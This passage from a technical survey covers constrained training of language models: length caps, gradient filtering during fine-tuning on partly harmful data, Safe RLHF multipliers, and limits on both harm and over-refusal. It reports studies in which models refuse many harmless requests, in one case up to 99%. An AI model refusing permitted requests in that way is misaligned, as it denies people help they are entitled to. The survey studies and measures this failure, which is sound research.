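These multipliers are estimated shadow prices, so the table traces the kind of marginal cost curve that Weitzman's comparison requires. The curve is almost vertical at the end, where raising the multiplier tenfold, from 1.66 to 17.37, lowers the mean cost by only 0.14. If a multiplier climbed like this during a run, the trainer would be close to a limit that the model cannot meet.

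"No solution" means only that choosing among the reference model's own responses is not enough, and training might still make safer responses more common. The calculation is also less reliable when $\beta$ is small, because a few responses carry nearly all the weight and LARA's error bound grows exponentially as $\beta$ shrinks. In the comparisons, LARA gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that leave the model unchanged, but Safe RLHF, which trains the model with an adaptive multiplier, did better.

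Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, start from a fixed set of human comparisons. They fit one reward model for the main objective and another for the constrained property, then solve for the multiplier. Because the search is over a single number and uses the best model for each value, the guarantee applies to the final multiplier without averaging. After $T$ steps, the violation is at most the error in the second reward model plus a term that shrinks in proportion to $1/(T+1)$. More steps shrink only the latter term. To offset the reward model's error, they tighten the limit by an estimate of that error and search for a multiplier that meets the tighter limit. The true limit then holds with high probability, at some loss on the main objective.

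They also show how large the multiplier can be. Suppose that some model beats the limit by a margin $\rho$ and has a score of $J_{\text{safe}}$ after the KL penalty, and that the best score without the limit is $J_{\text{free}}$. Then

$$\lambda^* \le \frac{J_{\text{free}} - J_{\text{safe}}}{\rho}.$$

If the scores are 5 and 3 and the margin is 0.1, the multiplier is at most 20. With a margin of 0.01, the bound is 200, which fits the steep rise in LARA's table. The formula can help set a ceiling for an adaptive multiplier when rewards are not simply 0 or 1. If the multiplier passes this bound, noise or slow training is a more likely cause than a high shadow price.

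Latham and Moharrami tested their method on about 74,000 comparisons of chatbot responses. They maximized an estimated safety score while requiring a minimum average helpfulness, and reduced the estimated shortfall in helpfulness from 0.239 to 0.001. On about 7,000 test comparisons there was no shortfall. This was an easy test, since the policy only had to choose between two existing responses to each prompt, and the same estimated rewards were used to solve the problem and to score the solution. They also used the average multiplier and an improvised step size, so their guarantee for the last step does not cover the result.

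In all of these methods, a fixed limit on a learned score, such as −4, has no meaning until the trainer has fixed the scale, for example by checking which scores people consider acceptable. Latham and Moharrami point out that comparisons between responses to the same prompt determine only differences in score, so adding a constant to every score would fit the data equally well. Requiring a certain improvement over the reference model avoids the problem because the constant cancels.

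Using the solved multiplier as a fixed coefficient for training would avoid a search, but a neural network trained for a limited time may not come close to the ideal model in the formula. Nothing would then correct its mean cost, which is the main weakness of a fixed penalty. The solved value is probably more useful as the starting point for an adaptive multiplier, which would then have only a small error to correct.

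## Imposing hard caps and blocking updates that break a limit

A hard cap is a limit that no gain on the main objective can offset. Trainers can impose one by withholding the reward from every response over the limit. This applies to every response during training but does not guarantee that the responses users get will stay within the limit. Trainers can also alter each update to the model's parameters so that a statistic of the whole model stays within a limit, in theory at every step.

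### Truncation

The simplest way to cap length is truncation, where the model stops generating at the cap and an unfinished response earns zero reward. Suppose the cap is 4,000 tokens and the model writes 16 responses to a problem. Ten would reach the correct answer without the cap, but only two reach it within the cap. Those two earn a reward of 1 and the other 14 earn 0, which GRPO turns into advantages of 2.65 and −0.38. The eight truncated responses that would have been correct are therefore penalized as much as the six wrong ones.

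In earlier experiments, truncation often reduced accuracy. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the training algorithm rather than the cap. The team trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, on about 40,000 competition problems with a cap of 4,000 tokens, and found that three things went wrong.

Tighter caps made the rewards noisier. Before training, the measured reward variance between responses to the same prompt was 0.29 with a cap of 16,000 tokens, 0.30 with 12,000, 0.32 with 8,000 and 0.40 with 4,000. Rewards of 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.27 in a group of 16, so these figures must be on some other scale, but the trend is clear. GRPO makes the noise worse by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards in each small group. If one response in 16 succeeds, its advantage is 3.87, compared with 1 when half the group succeeds, so a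 single lucky response can have a large influence on the update.

Their remedy is to subtract the group's mean as before but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. The lone success then counts 1.9 times as much as the ordinary one instead of 3.9 times. On AIME 2024 competition problems, accuracy kept falling with GRPO. With the new normalization, it began to recover after about 100 steps and ended around three points higher at a similar length. This experiment is better evidence than the paper's derivation that higher variance biases the advantages, because the derivation compares normalized advantages with unnormalized ones, which differ anyway.

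The model's responses also became too alike. GRPO limits how far one update can change a token's probability, usually to 20% in either direction. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe for reasoning models from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, explains why this holds back rare tokens. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while the limit for a token at 0.9 is 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that about 1% of tokens hit the limits, and that many of these were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which tend to begin a new line of reasoning. They raised the upper limit to 28%, as in DAPO, and the model's output became varied again.

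The third problem was a lack of training signal. Early in training, all 16 responses earned zero on about half of the prompts, mostly because they all ran over the cap. Later, all 16 were correct on nearly 40% of prompts. GRPO gets no training signal from a prompt when all its responses earn the same reward. In a run that didn't correct for this, responses settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the cap. Liu, Dong and colleagues think the model overfitted to easy prompts. These prompts probably have that effect indirectly, by taking places in the batch from problems that need longer answers.

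The solution, also from DAPO, is to discard these prompts and keep sampling until the batch is full. Length then dropped quickly before slowly rising back toward the cap as the model learned to use the tokens it was allowed.

The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks for models trained with all three changes. In the tests, responses could run to 32,000 tokens.

| Starting model | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
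|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 10,499 | 2,466 | 51.7% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 7,747 | 2,405 | 68.0% | 69.7% |

Length fell by 77% and 69%, and accuracy rose on every benchmark. Some of that rise presumably comes from the extra mathematics training. Determining how much the cap itself reduced accuracy would require a run with the three changes and no cap.

Short responses also reduce the time needed for repeated attempts. On one GPU, the capped 7-billion-parameter model could write 256 responses to an AIME problem in parallel in an average of 85 seconds, while the original model needed 93 seconds for a single response.

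Another 150 steps with a cap of 2,000 tokens on problems the model usually solved, and 4,000 on the rest, shortened responses by a further 10 to 15%. The result was less favorable for a stronger starting model, an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron. A cap of 6,000 tokens more than halved its average response length but lowered its AIME 2024 accuracy from 66.4% to 63.5%. The researchers blame the public training data, which may be too easy for such a model. They recovered the accuracy by taking only the largest quarter of the parameter changes, scaling them down by 30%, and adding them to the original model. Average length was then 46% below the original.

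### The optimizer or the penalty

Liu, Dong and colleagues conclude that the choice of training algorithm matters more than the form of the length penalty. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model with their three changes and four different length rewards: truncation, a cosine-shaped penalty, L1-Max and a reward called Laser. All four models fell on roughly the same accuracy-length curve, so changing the reward moved a model along the curve but not above it. The model trained with the Laser reward also beat the models that Laser's developers had released. Truncation required the least compute for training because it never generates tokens past the cap.

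This seems to conflict with the results for adaptive multipliers, where LACONIC beat several fixed rewards. Both projects started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and trained on the same problems, so their results on the four shared benchmarks are worth comparing.

| | DLER | LACONIC |
|---|---|---|
| Control on length | At most 4,000 tokens per response | Mean of at most 1,500 tokens |
| Algorithm | GRPO with three changes | Plain GRPO |
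| Accuracy | 49.1% → 53.3% | 46.7% → 44.6% |
| Tokens | 10,383 → 2,449 | 9,940 → 2,914 |

DLER gained about four points and LACONIC lost two, but their absolute scores are not comparable. The same untrained model scored 38.4% on the Minerva benchmark in one paper and 29.1% in the other, so the two teams must have tested or graded differently.

Because Liu and colleagues also cut off training responses at 4,000 tokens, their plain GRPO run closely resembled truncation without the three changes. It lost accuracy, which supports the view that the algorithm was the problem. But adding the multiplier then removed another 2,000 tokens without reducing accuracy, so with plain GRPO the form of the penalty mattered too. Neither paper tests an adaptive multiplier with the three changes. DLER compares four other rewards, and LACONIC does not include DLER among its baselines.

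### Softening the edge of the cap

*DAPO* replaces the sudden loss of reward at the cap with a slope. Responses of up to 16,384 tokens incur no penalty. Over the next 4,096 tokens the penalty rises steadily from 0 to 1, and generation stops at 20,480:

$$\text{penalty} = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{L - 16384}{4096},\; 0,\; 1\right).$$

A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. A correct response of 18,432 tokens, halfway through the soft zone, therefore scores 0.5.

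DAPO aimed to improve accuracy, and used its cap to limit the compute needed for training. The team started from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, added its techniques one at a time, and measured accuracy on AIME 2024.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| + ignoring responses that hit the cap | 36% |
| + higher upper limit on probability changes | 38% |
| + soft zone | 41% |
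| + equal weight for every token | 42% |
| + discarding prompts with equal rewards | 50% |

Ignoring truncated responses gained six points, presumably because penalizing them had discouraged sound reasoning that ran long. The soft zone added another three. Each gain depends on which techniques the team had already added, so the table can't be used to rank them.

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* extends the soft zone to agents with a different budget in every episode. Lamb and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, where an agent carries out requests by writing code, and on BabyAI, a simple grid world. The budget limited steps, tokens or calls to other programs, and the agent saw after each turn how much it had left. For a budget $B$ and spending $C$, the soft zone runs from $B$ to $2B$:

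$$\text{penalty} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{C}{B} - 1,\; 0,\; 1\right).$$

The factor of one half adjusts for rewards being 0 and 1 instead of −1 and 1. With a budget of 20 steps, an agent that succeeds in 30 steps earns a reward of 0.75.

Lamb and colleagues trained agents with ten budget-based rewards, using the same algorithm for each. They measured how often agents succeeded within the budget and how far each method fell short of the best one at each budget. The table gives the average shortfall for six of the methods.

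| What happens to an agent that goes over budget | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
| The episode stops (truncation) | 7.6 points |
| It continues but earns 0 | 3.3 points |
| It continues but earns −1 | 6.0 points |
| Soft zone | 14.0 points |
| Adaptive multiplier on how often agents overspend | 7.5 points |
| Adaptive multiplier and soft zone | 2.9 points |

The soft zone did worst on its own, probably because it is too lenient. Even an agent that uses three times its budget earns 0.5 if it succeeds, more than it would for failing within the budget. The soft zone did best when combined with a multiplier, which adds a penalty for any overrun.

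Truncation and the rule in the second row give the same reward to an episode that goes over budget. They differ only in that under truncation the agent never takes the actions beyond the limit, so training cannot discourage them. Letting the episode finish added about four points, though it takes more computation. A reward of −1 generally produced the agents that stayed within budget most often, but they succeeded somewhat less often.

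Even when the same algorithm was used with every reward, the average shortfall ranged from 3 to 14 points, so the form of the penalty mattered a lot here, contrary to what DLER would suggest. The settings differ in many ways, however, and a penalty that works at one fixed length may not teach an agent to follow a stated budget. Most of the comparisons also rest on a single training run each, so the difference between 2.9 and 3.3 points means little. Lamb and colleagues add that none of the agents complied perfectly, so enforcing a strict budget still requires a cutoff when the agent is in use.

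### Sharing one cap between several problems

A cap on each response gives easy and hard problems the same limit. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by putting three problems in one prompt and capping the whole response at 5,120 tokens. The reward depends on how many of the three answers are correct and whether they are in the right format. If the model uses 4,000 tokens on the first problem, it has only 1,120 left for the other two. The shared cap works like a limit on the mean number of tokens per problem in each group of three.

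The models still used fewer tokens when they solved problems one at a time. A 1.5-billion-parameter model used 40 to 63% fewer on five benchmarks, and a 4-billion-parameter model used 16 to 32% fewer. The larger model also became more accurate on all five. The smaller one improved on three but fell from 40.0% to 33.3% on AIME 2025 (a difference of two problems out of 30) and from 91.4% to 87.6% on MATH-500.

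The cap allowed about 1,700 tokens per problem, but the larger model still averaged 17,498 on AIME 2025, down from 20,773. A trainer with a serving budget could not have predicted the final length from the cap.

Yang and colleagues claim more broadly that hard constraints are fundamentally better than penalties for controlling length. Their evidence is a comparison with a fixed penalty proportional to length, run at two weights on accuracy. Both penalty runs collapsed into short, wrong answers. This penalty applies from the first token, like the linear cost that made responses collapse in an experiment with LACONIC. The comparison did not include a rectified penalty or an adaptive multiplier. Arora and Zanette's reward also uses a fixed coefficient, but at most settings it shortened responses without this collapse. The result is therefore evidence against one kind of penalty, but only weak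 evidence against others.

### Letting the model's own answers set the cap

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HMPO*, give every problem its own cap. The model writes ten responses, and the cap $b$ is the median length of the correct ones. A correct response of length $L$ then earns

$$\min\!\left(1,\; \cos\frac{\pi L}{2b} + 0.8\right) \quad \text{if } L < b,$$

and every other response earns zero. If the median is 4,000 tokens, a correct response earns 1 at any length up to about 3,490, and 0.84 at 3,900. At 4,000 it earns nothing. The paper describes the cosine as a soft landing, but most of the drop comes at the cap itself.

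If a problem is so hard that only one response in ten is correct, that response's length is the median for correct responses. It is therefore not below the cap, so it earns zero and the model learns nothing from it.

Hard problems get higher caps because their correct answers are longer, and the trainer doesn't have to set the caps by hand. But the cap tightens as the model's answers get shorter, so it never settles at a level the trainer chose. The number of training steps determines how short the answers become, and the best balance came after only 16 to 24 steps. The method suits a trainer who wants shorter answers in general, but it is of little use for meeting a stated limit.

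The results cover larger models than most work on length. Over five benchmarks, including code and science, average length fell by 46% for a 9-billion-parameter model, 42% for a 35-billion model and 19% for a 122-billion model. Average accuracy fell by less than a point for all three. ThinkPrune's preset caps lowered accuracy by 7.2 and 10.0 points on the two smaller models, but they also shortened responses much more, by 64% and 72%. ThinkPrune had come within a point of the best method in the experiments with LACONIC, so the tightness of a cap probably matters more here than how it is set.

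### Turning a limit on bad cases into something smooth

Caps on responses work through the reward, so the trainer only finds out afterwards what the model does. Entesari and Fazlyab apply the limit to the parameters directly. Their method is for supervised fine-tuning and uses a second set of prompts with safe answers that the model should not forget. They let the log-probability of the safe answer drop by more than $\tau$ on at most a share $\alpha$ of these prompts.

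A count of bad cases gives an optimizer no direction, because a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves the count the same. Entesari and Fazlyab replace the count with a ramp that is never below it. For a prompt with degradation $\Delta$, the ramp is

$$\phi(\Delta) = \max\big(0,\; 1 + s(\Delta - \tau)\big),$$

where $s$ is its slope. It equals 1 at $\Delta = \tau$ and is higher beyond that, so the average of $\phi$ is at least the true share of bad cases. The constraint becomes

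$$g = \text{average of } \phi - \alpha \le 0,$$

and any model that meets it also meets the original limit on the same prompts.

With the main experiments' $\tau$ of 0.1 and $\alpha$ of 0.05, and a slope of $s = 10$, the ramp simplifies to $\max(0, 10\Delta)$. The constraint then requires the average degradation, counting improvements as zero, to be at most 0.005, the same bound that Markov's inequality gave for guaranteeing the 5% limit through a mean. In practice, this is very strict. If every prompt degraded by 0.01, none would come near the threshold of 0.1, but the ramp would average 0.1, so $g$ would be $0.1 - 0.05 = 0.05$ and the model would violate the constraint.

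A steeper ramp allows more small changes but overcounts large ones. With $s = 100$, degradations below 0.09 count as zero, but one of 0.4 counts as 31 bad cases. With a gentler ramp of $s = 1$, a prompt that has not degraded still counts as 0.9 of a bad case, so the model violates the constraint before training begins.

### The smallest change to the update

Let $u$ be the direction in which ordinary fine-tuning would move the parameters, and let $n$ be the gradient of $g$, the direction in which the constraint gets worse fastest. The method looks for the direction $d$ closest to $u$ that satisfies

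$$n \cdot d \le -\kappa g.$$

The left side is the rate at which $g$ rises. While the model is inside the limit, $g$ is negative and the condition allows some rise. Once the model is over the limit, $g$ must fall. The constant $\kappa$ sets how quickly the model may use up its remaining room. This problem has an exact solution:

$$d = u - \lambda n, \qquad \lambda = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{n \cdot u + \kappa g}{\lVert n \rVert^2}\right).$$

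If the planned step already satisfies the condition, $\lambda$ is zero and the step goes ahead unchanged. Otherwise, the method subtracts just enough of $n$ to satisfy it. Here $\lambda$ acts like a Lagrange multiplier that the algorithm recomputes at every step without using past violations. It can therefore act before a violation occurs, whereas an adaptive multiplier rises only afterwards.

In an example model with two parameters, $u = (3, 1)$ and $n = (1, 2)$, so the planned step raises $g$ at a rate of $n \cdot u = 5$. The learning rate is 0.01 and $\kappa$ is 100.

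| $g$ before | Highest allowed rate | $\lambda$ | Direction $d$ | $g$ after | Progress kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 5 | 0 | (3, 1) | 0 | 100% |
| −0.01 | 1 | 0.8 | (2.2, −0.6) | 0 | 60% |
| +0.01 | −1 | 1.2 | (1.8, −1.4) | 0 | 40% |

In the second row, the unchanged step would have taken $g$ from −0.01 to 0.04. The corrected step stops at the limit and keeps 60% of the progress on the main objective, measured as $u \cdot d$ divided by $u \cdot u$. All three rows end at zero because $\kappa$ is the inverse of the learning rate, the value Entesari and Fazlyab also use. With this value, a single step may use up all the remaining room and should also repair any violation.

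### What noise does to the guarantee

The guarantee requires exact values of $g$ and $n$ and very small steps. In practice, the algorithm estimates both values from ten safety prompts at a time. If 5% of all prompts have degraded badly, about 60% of these batches contain none of them. The estimate of $g$ can then be well within the limit even when the model is at its limit, so the algorithm takes the planned step without correcting it. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest adding a buffer to the estimate so that the correction starts earlier. A buffer makes violations rarer but doesn't restore the guarantee, and it slows progress on the main objective somewhat.

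The experiments also depart from the theory in two other ways. They use the AdamW optimizer, which rescales the step separately for each parameter, so the actual step may not satisfy the condition even if $d$ does. They also use a learning rate of 0.00001, which makes $\kappa$ equal to 100,000. At that value, if the estimate of $g$ is just 0.01 above the limit, the condition requires $g$ to fall at a rate of 1,000. Unless the gradients are very large, the correction is then much larger than the planned step. The method probably behaves much like a switch, with ordinary fine-tuning when the batch looks safe and safety training when it doesn't.

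### Results on poisoned data

In their experiments, Entesari and Fazlyab first trained three models on 5,000 safe responses, then fine-tuned them on 1,000 examples, half from an ordinary task and half harmful requests with harmful answers. A classifier judged the models' responses to 700 new harmful prompts. The table shows the share it flagged as harmful, followed by accuracy on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. SafeGrad, one of seven baselines, also edits the gradient, removing the part that conflicts with staying close to the safety-trained model.

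| Model | After safety training | Plain fine-tuning | SafeGrad | Filtered updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 35.0%, 17.0% | 63.7%, 63.3% | 49.5%, 54.2% | 36.0%, 26.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.6%, 25.0% | 68.1%, 30.0% | 61.3%, 31.7% | 54.8%, 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.6%, 17.5% | 89.4%, 35.5% | 82.4%, 35.8% | 79.4%, 26.8% |

Filtering kept the share of harmful responses within about a percentage point of its starting value, and the models still learned something. With the smallest model, two baselines produced as few harmful responses or fewer, but their accuracy on GSM8K ended below the starting 17%. On the two easier tasks, which involve classifying short texts, filtering reduced accuracy little or not at all. With filtering, the amount of harmful data also made little difference on these tasks. On one of them, as the harmful share of the data rose from 5% to 50%, harmful responses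 from Qwen3.5-4B rose from 31% to 34% with filtering and from 43% to 55% without it.

On GSM8K, Qwen3.5-4B solved twice as many problems with SafeGrad as with the stricter method, but SafeGrad allowed 13.5 points more harm. Which result is better depends on whether the trainer treats safety as a requirement or a preference.

Keeping a model close to its starting point also helps only if that starting point is safe. The safety training had raised Llama's harmful share from 55% to 79% and Qwen3.5-9B's from 43% to 55%. When Entesari and Fazlyab started instead from a version of Qwen3.5-4B with a harmful share of only 20%, the share still rose to between 35% and 38% with filtering, depending on the task. The constraint measures the log-probability of safe answers rather than the harmfulness of what the model writes. They suggest that this measure misses part of what made this version safer, and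 that the version probably needed a tighter $\tau$.

### The extra backward pass

Computing $n$ requires a second forward and backward pass at every step. On Qwen3.5-4B, this raised the time per step from 137 to 282 milliseconds and increased memory use by about 15%. SafeGrad took 335 milliseconds per step.

A Lagrange multiplier avoids most of this extra computation, because the trainer can add the weighted constraint to the loss and run a single backward pass. Entesari and Fazlyab tried a Lagrange multiplier version with the same ramp and limit. The table shows the harmful share and accuracy for Qwen3.5-4B.

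| Task | Filtered updates | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 31.7%, 94.0% | 31.1%, 94.0% |
| AG News (topics) | 32.4%, 93.0% | 34.6%, 93.5% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 30.3%, 14.0% | 38.0%, 15.5% |

The two methods performed about equally on the classification tasks. Filtering was clearly safer on GSM8K, but both models ended up less accurate there than before fine-tuning. The filtered model's 14.0% is also far below the 26.7% the same method averaged in the main experiment, where accuracy varied widely between runs. For someone already using a multiplier, these results are weak evidence that filtering is worth doubling the time per step.

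## Keeping refusal, toxicity and harm within limits

A model can meet any limit on harmful answers by refusing every request. It can also avoid toxic language by staying away from whole subjects, such as the history of racism. Because meeting one limit can cause a different failure, the trainer needs a second limit on that failure and a method that can enforce both.

### What happens when a model learns only to refuse

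Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, tested the extreme case as a baseline for their method. They used six Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and five kinds of request: crime, hate speech, health advice, legal opinions and sexual content. For each of the 30 combinations, they fine-tuned the model on about 700 requests of one kind, each followed by a standard refusal. They tested it on 500 new requests of that kind and 500 ordinary harmless ones.

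After fine-tuning, the models refused 93–100% of the harmful requests and 18.6–99.2% of the harmless ones, up from at most 1.4% of the harmless ones before. The training data contained no requests that the model should answer, so a model could fit it perfectly by refusing everything. A trainer who tested only harmful requests would have approved nearly all of these models.

For another baseline, Kasliwal and colleagues trained one copy of the model to refuse harmful requests and another to comply with them, then added an adjustable multiple of the difference between their parameters to the original model. The table lists the share of harmless requests that Gemma-3-4B refused, followed by the share of harmful ones.

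| Strength | Hate speech | Crime | Health advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6%, 78.0% | 1.0%, 59.4% | 0.6%, 13.4% |
| 1.0 | 1.0%, 86.4% | 2.2%, 83.6% | 4.2%, 47.2% |
| 1.5 | 1.4%, 92.4% | 7.8%, 96.0% | 40.2%, 89.0% |
| 2.0 | 4.2%, 96.8% | 42.0%, 99.2% | 89.2%, 99.0% |

The strength plays the same role as a fixed penalty coefficient. None of the values meets both limits in the running example, which are to refuse at most 2% of harmless requests and at least 95% of harmful ones. For health advice, raising the strength from 1.0 to 1.5 increases over-refusal by 36 percentage points, so a trainer aiming for 10% over-refusal would have to choose the strength precisely.

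For their own method, Kasliwal and colleagues chose the strength that gave the highest refusal rate on harmful requests under a hard cap on over-refusal. The cap was 10%, or 15% for health and legal questions, where it is less clear what the model should refuse. The resulting models refused between 14% and 93% of the harmful requests. One model exceeded its 10% cap, refusing 12.8% of the harmless test requests.

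### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of limiting harm with a Lagrange multiplier during fine-tuning. Its annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful but a refusal is safer, so it is unclear which is better overall. Annotators agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but only 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

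The annotators also labeled each response as safe or harmful, using 14 categories from hate speech to financial crime. A reward model learned from the helpfulness comparisons, and a cost model learned from both the harmlessness comparisons and the labels. Comparisons alone would leave the zero point of the cost arbitrary. The labels fix it, because the cost model also has to satisfy

$$P(\text{harmful}) = \sigma\big(C(x,y)\big),$$

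where $C$ is the cost and $\sigma$ the logistic function. A cost of 0 means an even chance that the response is harmful, and a cost of −3 means about 5%.

Dai and colleagues then trained Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, in three rounds. The limit on mean cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. The stricter limit left less room for very safe responses to offset harmful ones. In each round they collected new judgments and trained new reward and cost models. From the second round on, they also wrote prompts to attack the latest model.

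Annotators labeled 53.08% of the original model's responses as harmful, compared with 2.45% of the model's responses after the third round. In human comparisons, the final model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. Under the usual Elo formula, it would beat the original in about 89% of comparisons on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. These gains come from the whole program, including the new data and the attack prompts, so they don't measure the effect of the multiplier alone.

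### Seven fixed coefficients

To test the adaptive multiplier, Dai and colleagues also trained models on $R - \nu C$, where $R$ is the reward and $\nu$ is a coefficient fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with the original model's on helpfulness and harmlessness. Values of 0.01 and 0.5 improved helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and values of 5 or more did the reverse. Values of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the adaptive multiplier.

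A high coefficient fails because training keeps making safe responses safer. With a coefficient of 100, a response with a cost of −6 scores 300 points more than one with a cost of −3, although the cost model rates both as at least 95% likely to be safe. The model can easily lower its cost by refusing or saying very little. With a coefficient of 0.01, one extra point of helpfulness makes up for 100 points of cost, so training almost ignores harm. An adaptive multiplier falls once the mean cost is below the limit, which removes the incentive to reduce cost much further.

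The experiment does not show that every fixed coefficient is worse, because the best one could lie between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5. It also lacks a run with the coefficient fixed at the value where the multiplier settled. The seven coefficients give a range of trade-offs, but the multiplier gives only one because it was run with a single limit.

The scale of the updates may also have mattered. Dai and colleagues divide the combined update by $1 + \lambda$, so a larger multiplier does not make the whole update larger, but their formula for the fixed coefficients has no such division. A coefficient of 100 might therefore have made the KL penalty negligible, and the model could have drifted much further from its starting point.

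Win rates do not measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, because a slightly evasive answer and a flat refusal can both lose the same comparison.

Peng and colleagues later showed that Safe RLHF's limit on average harm can hide harmful responses. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* got more safe responses by using a fixed rectified penalty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet the limit.

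Li and colleagues caused instability by using larger step sizes than the original Safe RLHF runs, so their result gives little reason to doubt those runs. Their multiplier's step size was 0.5, compared with at most 0.04 in Safe RLHF, and their model's learning rate was about five times as high.

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sets a stricter goal, that every model run during training meets all the harmlessness limits. Its algorithm uses human safety judgments to estimate cautiously how much room remains under each limit, so it turns back from a limit earlier when the data are uncertain. This would matter most to a trainer who collects feedback from real users during training.

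### One multiplier for each limit

*Safety as a Budget* (2026), which concerns models that take both images and text, limits harm and over-refusal separately:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[p_h] \le \varepsilon_h, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}[p_r] \le \varepsilon_r.$$

Here $p_h$ is the probability, according to a scorer, that a response gives real help with a harmful request, and $p_r$ is the probability that it declines a harmless one. The labels for which requests are harmful come from the training data, not the scorer, because scoring models tend to flag harmless requests, and a reward based on their labels would encourage refusal.

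Each limit has its own multiplier, which depends only on the requests that limit covers. In the running example, $\varepsilon_h$ is 0.05 and $\varepsilon_r$ is 0.02. If the model answers 8% of harmful requests and refuses 1% of harmless ones, the harm multiplier rises and the refusal multiplier falls.

Plain GRPO can disable one of these multipliers. In *Safety as a Budget*, the basic reward for a response to a harmful request is $1 - p_h$. If the trainer subtracts $\lambda_h p_h$ from it, the score becomes

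$$1 - (1 + \lambda_h)\,p_h.$$

GRPO's normalization cancels the factor $1 + \lambda_h$, as it can cancel the coefficient of a length penalty. The harm multiplier $\lambda_h$ then has no effect on the update.

This happens because each request belongs to only one of the two sets, so the limits trade off against each other across requests. To preserve this trade-off, the trainer can divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch or skip the division. The problem does not arise in this form if the basic reward for a harmful request also includes something other than harm, such as a helpfulness score.

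### When no model can meet both limits

Multipliers can solve a problem with several limits only if a solution exists. In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the standard assumption that at least one model meets every limit with room to spare.

Suppose the model in effect scores each request by how harmful it looks and refuses if the score is above a cutoff $t$. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 0 for harmless requests and 3 for harmful ones. The model then answers a fraction $\Phi(t - 3)$ of the harmful requests and refuses a fraction $\Phi(-t)$ of the harmless ones, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

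No cutoff lets the model both refuse at most 2% of harmless requests and answer at most 5% of harmful ones. The first limit requires a cutoff of at least 2.05, and at 2.05 the model answers 17% of harmful requests. The second requires a cutoff of at most 1.36, and at 1.36 the model refuses 8.8% of harmless requests.

For simplicity, ignore the main objective and assume that training finds the best cutoff for the current multipliers. It minimizes $\lambda_h \Phi(t-3) + \lambda_r \Phi(-t)$, which gives

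$$t = \frac{3}{2} + \frac{1}{3}\ln\frac{\lambda_r}{\lambda_h}.$$

Both multipliers start at 1 and have a step size of 1, so a violation of two percentage points adds 0.02.

| Step | Harm multiplier | Refusal multiplier | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 100 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 7.8% | 5.7% |
| 1,000 | 29 | 38 | 7.8% | 5.7% |

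Between steps 100 and 1,000, both multipliers grow about eightfold, but the model's behavior hardly changes because only their ratio affects the cutoff. In a real run with a main objective, the growing multipliers would gradually outweigh that objective. If two multipliers keep rising together while the rates they control stay the same, the limits probably conflict.

Ceilings on the multipliers would stop their growth, but they would also set a compromise that nobody deliberately chose. With the same ceiling for both, the cutoff would end at 1.5 and both error rates at 6.7%. It is better to decide which limit to loosen, or to help the model tell the two kinds of request apart. Both limits can be met when the centers of the distributions are at least 3.7 apart.

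The results for Gemma-3-4B suggest that a distance of 3 is realistic. If the model worked like this example, its refusal rates for crime at strengths of 1.0 and 1.5 would imply distances of 3.0 and 3.2. For hate speech, the rates at strengths of 1.5 and 2.0 would imply a distance of about 3.6, slightly less than needed to meet both limits. For health advice, the distance would be only about 1.5 to 1.7.

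In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to distinguish harmful requests from ordinary ones using a model's internal activations. The classifiers did this well, but they treated harmless requests that look harmful, and that models often refuse, much like harmful ones. Training the model to refuse one group therefore tends to affect the other. One existing defense they tested on Llama3-8B-Instruct reduced the attack success rate to 5.46%, but the model then refused 75.96% of the harmless requests in their over-refusal test.

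### Competing rewards for reasoning and answers

Changing the multipliers moves a model along its trade-off between harm and over-refusal. To improve the trade-off itself, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) trains a model to consider the harmful reading of a request before deciding how to answer.

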